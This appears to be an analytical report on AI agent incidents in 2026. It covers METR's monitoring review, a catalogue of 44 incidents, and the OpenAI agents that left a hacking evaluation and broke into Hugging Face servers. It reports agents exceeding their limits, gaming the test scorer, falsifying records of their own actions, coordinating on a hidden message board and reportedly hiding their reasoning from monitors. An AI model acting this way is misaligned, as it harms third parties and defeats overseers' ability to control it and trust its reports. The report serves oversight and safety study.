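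The companies' monitoring caught many cases of bad behaviour but varied in quality. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Monitors could cover the equivalent in a model, because the most advanced models still worked through hard problems in readable text. METR's reassurance about monitoring depends on models continuing to do this.

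METR admits that it left some information out of the published report and marked a redaction only when it thought the missing information was highly relevant to its conclusions. It also dropped some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to the assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. These choices probably made the companies look slightly better.

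### Forty-four recorded incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. METR scored each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task.

| Source of the incidents | Number |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of the companies' models | 18 |
| Anthropic's published system cards | 21 |
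| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared a case anonymously | 2 |

Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled even a user who looked more closely. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught every case. METR believes most of the 24 published cases happened in real use rather than in tests, and it excluded tests designed to provoke bad behaviour.

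The list doesn't show how often agents misbehave, because nobody has published the number of tasks they completed without trouble. METR picked its 18 cases from more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating. Anthropic's large share of the list may mean only that it publishes more than its competitors. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

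### The attack on Hugging Face

The best test of the trusted-insider argument so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff were running ExploitGym, a routine evaluation of how well a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. An internal-only research model did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and only a few staff used it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to customers, played a smaller part.

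The agents left their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, though nobody at OpenAI had asked them to. They ran their own commands on 41 of its production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained passwords and a limited amount of internal data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" that showed agents could "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

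OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 then took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI confirmed the 700 figure, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

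OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on the evaluation, and 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. That is 3.5% if the total was 20,000, or 1% if it was 70,000. Even 1% is at least ten times the share of human employees that Google DeepMind thinks could be insider threats. The comparison is rough, because these agents were taking an extremely hard hacking test rather than doing ordinary office work. They also influenced one another, so the 700 attackers count as one failure rather than 700 independent ones. Well over half of the agents that joined the message board went on to attack.

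### Why the agents did it

Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible. These 198 were 22% of all the tasks but 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to try something outside the rules.

METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI (2026) had first explained the attack as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. But within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the required answers without doing the tasks, and they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make that check, so the attack gained them nothing.

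Many of the agents recognised that they were going beyond their task. One noted that it should not harm real systems and paused, but carried on after another agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation. Others refused to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical" in its reasoning and left. Some agents tried to stop others from transferring private data.

OpenAI's training had encouraged some of this behaviour. In one training task, an agent found a way to copy the program it was supposed to recreate and received a high reward. Such shortcuts became more common during at least one of the training runs that produced the research model. The people who designed the training presumably did not intend to teach a model to break into computers, but it still learned related habits.

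The investigation's three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI, mostly studying events from 7 to 13 July. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, and METR says these agents were often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. The counts are therefore approximate, and METR says its data did not include a small fraction of the activity.

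One finding suggests that agents had become harder to monitor since the spring. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents falsified parts of the record of their own actions, though always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use, possibly because those tools rely on a different record.

### What staff noticed, and when

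| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for one another during training, and some reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw both in late May |
| 27 June | Searched OpenAI's research network during an ExploitGym run | Staff traced an alert to the agents, but the on-call team advised that the run could continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded a shared internal service until it failed | Staff found that someone had gained administrator access, made repairs and restarted the tests |
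| 8–13 July | Rebuilt the message board and attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect the attack |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced a breach, and OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19–21 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI received an alert, linked its agents to the breach and disclosed it |

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, without knowing that its own agents were responsible. It realized they were on 20 July, nine days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

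Nothing suggests that anyone ignored the warnings in bad faith. Hacking tests produce suspicious network activity, so the on-call staff may have thought the June alert showed the test working as intended. The leaders who handled the early July failure did not understand how important the message board was, although another team had seen it weeks earlier. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these early signs could have led to a faster response.

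The agents produced the 70,000 messages and files in about five days. At ten seconds each, one person would need about 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks, to read them, so automated monitoring was the only realistic way to follow the attack as it happened. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's systems failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation.

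### Incidents outside hacking tests

OpenAI agents have taken actions nobody asked for during ordinary tasks, not only during hacking tests. This matters because a model that attacks computers in a hacking test might still behave well on ordinary work. In May, an agent in training tried to get onto the internet because its spreadsheet task depended on online files it couldn't open. A few days later, another agent left a note asking others for a missing scientific file. A critic's account in OODA Loop's *What Happened* stresses that these models built their first message board without "the excuse" of a hacking test.

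OpenAI's agents also used other people's websites to communicate. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by agents on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) said that the agents used more than ten other sites, but that this activity did not amount to hacking.

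On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also used US government websites in unexpected ways. Huamani and Burke (2026) report in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* that the agents took public information from two sites run by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, and from the Census Bureau. OpenAI found no sign that the agents had used the regulator's credentials, seen non-public information or changed anything. Most of the activity it had reviewed came from routine research tasks in which agents looked for answers on the web.

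The research organisation Transluce found somewhat more aggressive behaviour. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes two crude hacking attempts that failed, one against a US Department of Education site and the other against Canada's national archives. Other agents probed sites belonging to the White House, several federal departments and five states, sometimes breaking the sites' rules. Transluce could not clearly attribute all of this to OpenAI, and it found no case in which an agent obtained non-public information.

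As far as is known, these episodes did little harm, and collecting public data from a government website is often acceptable. The episodes matter because they show agents exceeding their limits on ordinary tasks, such as a harmless request for census figures, as well as in hacking tests.

### Whether the attack was a special case

OpenAI had removed some safeguards before the ExploitGym runs to measure the models' full abilities. Its later experiments suggest that this made a great difference, since the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same evaluation could fall more than a hundredfold with the software and standing instructions that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. OpenAI was already monitoring the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but not of the agents in this test. It says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

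The attack is therefore poor evidence of how a well-monitored coding agent behaves on a normal working day. But internal use routinely includes tests with reduced safeguards. And if a company makes each agent a hundred times less likely to misbehave but runs a hundred times as many agents, it can expect as much misbehavior as before.

OpenAI never planned to release the research model, so customers would not have encountered it. That is less reassuring about internal use, because a model could do serious damage without ever facing the checks that precede a release. The released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part in the attack. On 19 July, a different internal model used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's services.

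The damage was limited. Nobody is known to have been hurt, OpenAI's customers lost no data, and the losses were far below the $1 billion that California's law treats as catastrophic. The agents had taken over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, but Modal told reporters that its own platform was not compromised "in any way", according to Axios' *Second OpenAI agent incident tied to cybersecurity testing benchmark* (2026).

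However, the agents had enough access to do much more. They had administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure and had collected passwords for its cloud accounts, code and internal messaging. Inside OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. The harm stayed small largely because the agents were trying to raise their test score. A model with a more destructive aim, or one that mistakenly treated deleting servers as a way to raise its score, could have caused far more damage.

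People and their security tools eventually stopped the agents. On 20 July OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and within days they shut down the research model. This fits METR's view from the spring that agents could not withstand a determined effort to stop them. But OpenAI's discovery came too late to protect Hugging Face, which had already detected and contained the intrusion on its systems.

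OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluations. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. These rules would probably have stopped the July attack much earlier if staff had followed them.

### Whether trustworthy staff made a difference

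OpenAI's research model met the trusted-insider argument's conditions about as well as any model could. It had few users, all of them OpenAI staff, and running such evaluations is specialist work. OpenAI has not accused any of them of wanting an attack. If one of them had been a spy who launched the evaluation in the usual way and did nothing else, the agents would still have attacked Hugging Face.

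The small number of users may even have made the problem harder to see. A few people were running tens of thousands of agents. With 20 people and 20,000 agents, for example, each person would have had 1,000 to watch. The model also had no customers who might have noticed strange behavior.

Trusted testers at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had similar trouble. They gave agents simulated networks to attack and named several systems that were off limits. OpenAI reports that the institute identified 19 events in which agents went beyond what it had authorised. GPT-5.6 Sol was involved in two, and models from another company in the rest. As at OpenAI, the testers had disabled some safeguards, and they had also given the agents live internet access. But like OpenAI's staff, they did not want an agent to attack a real system.

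The staff's skill and judgment did matter. Someone could have stopped the run on 27 June, and with better communication, teams might have recognized the message board's importance in May. Standing instructions for the agents to stay within bounds might also have prevented much of the attack. These are reasons to train staff and give them clear authority to stop a test, but a background check would not have changed any of those decisions.

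Employees' honesty mattered more after the agents had acted. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found evidence of a connection, and told the public the next day. A dishonest employee who had read the message board could have used the stolen passwords for their own attack. OpenAI was less open about the German wiki. Satter reported for Reuters that its officials had known about that incident for weeks before they acknowledged it publicly. Trustworthy staff can therefore reduce the harm from a model's misbehaviour, even when they haven't prevented the misbehaviour.

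### How Anthropic rates its own models

In June, Anthropic described the alignment risk from Claude Mythos 5 as "very low", and it repeated that rating when it corrected the model's system card. In August, its company-wide assessment raised the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". Anthropic cited the recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

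The two labels don't translate into probabilities, so the size of the change is unclear. Anthropic attributed the change to the behavior of models, not to anything its employees had done or to doubts about their loyalty. That behavior included intrusions by its own models during misconfigured tests. Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing.

A model can behave better on average than its predecessor and still pose more risk. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* notes that Anthropic called Mythos Preview its "best-aligned model" so far, and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. If a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one but does three times as much harm each time, the expected harm rises by 50%. A company's internal models tend to be its most capable, so they are especially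 likely to show this pattern.

Anthropic's separate risk report on Mythos Preview lists six main ways the model might contribute to serious harm, including sabotaging safety research, poisoning the training data of later models and running a persistent rogue deployment inside the company. None requires a malicious user, so Anthropic's analysis treats the model as the source of the risk and staff mainly as people who might catch its misbehavior.

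### The models that companies have not released

Some employees think the newest unreleased models are harder to control than any the public has seen. Mills reported in November that models inside Anthropic and OpenAI had become difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain in internal tests. These models are far more capable than the ones on sale. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had tried to prove for more than 150 years.

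The most worrying claim from Mills's sources is that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning altogether or write a "cover story" for the people and programs that check it. In July, OpenAI's agents had reasoned very explicitly about their attempts to deceive the scorer, and METR's confidence in monitoring depended on models thinking in readable text. If the newest models no longer reliably show their reasoning this way, METR's conclusion from the spring may not apply to them.

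Mills had enough sources that the concern is unlikely to be confined to a few unhappy employees. But the sources are anonymous, and the article contains no test results showing how often models hide their reasoning or how much harm they could do. The earlier *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, September 2026) has a similar weakness, because the incidents it describes were still under investigation and some may turn out to be harmless. OpenAI's review of its agents' internet use, for instance, has so far found mostly routine research.

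People inside and outside the two companies are now debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The trusted-insider argument supports this, because far fewer people would be able to misuse the models. It would do much less to prevent misbehaviour by the models themselves, since the model that led the attack on Hugging Face was already internal-only. It could even increase that risk if a company felt safer and so gave the model more work and more access. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company is also responsible for how it uses models itself.
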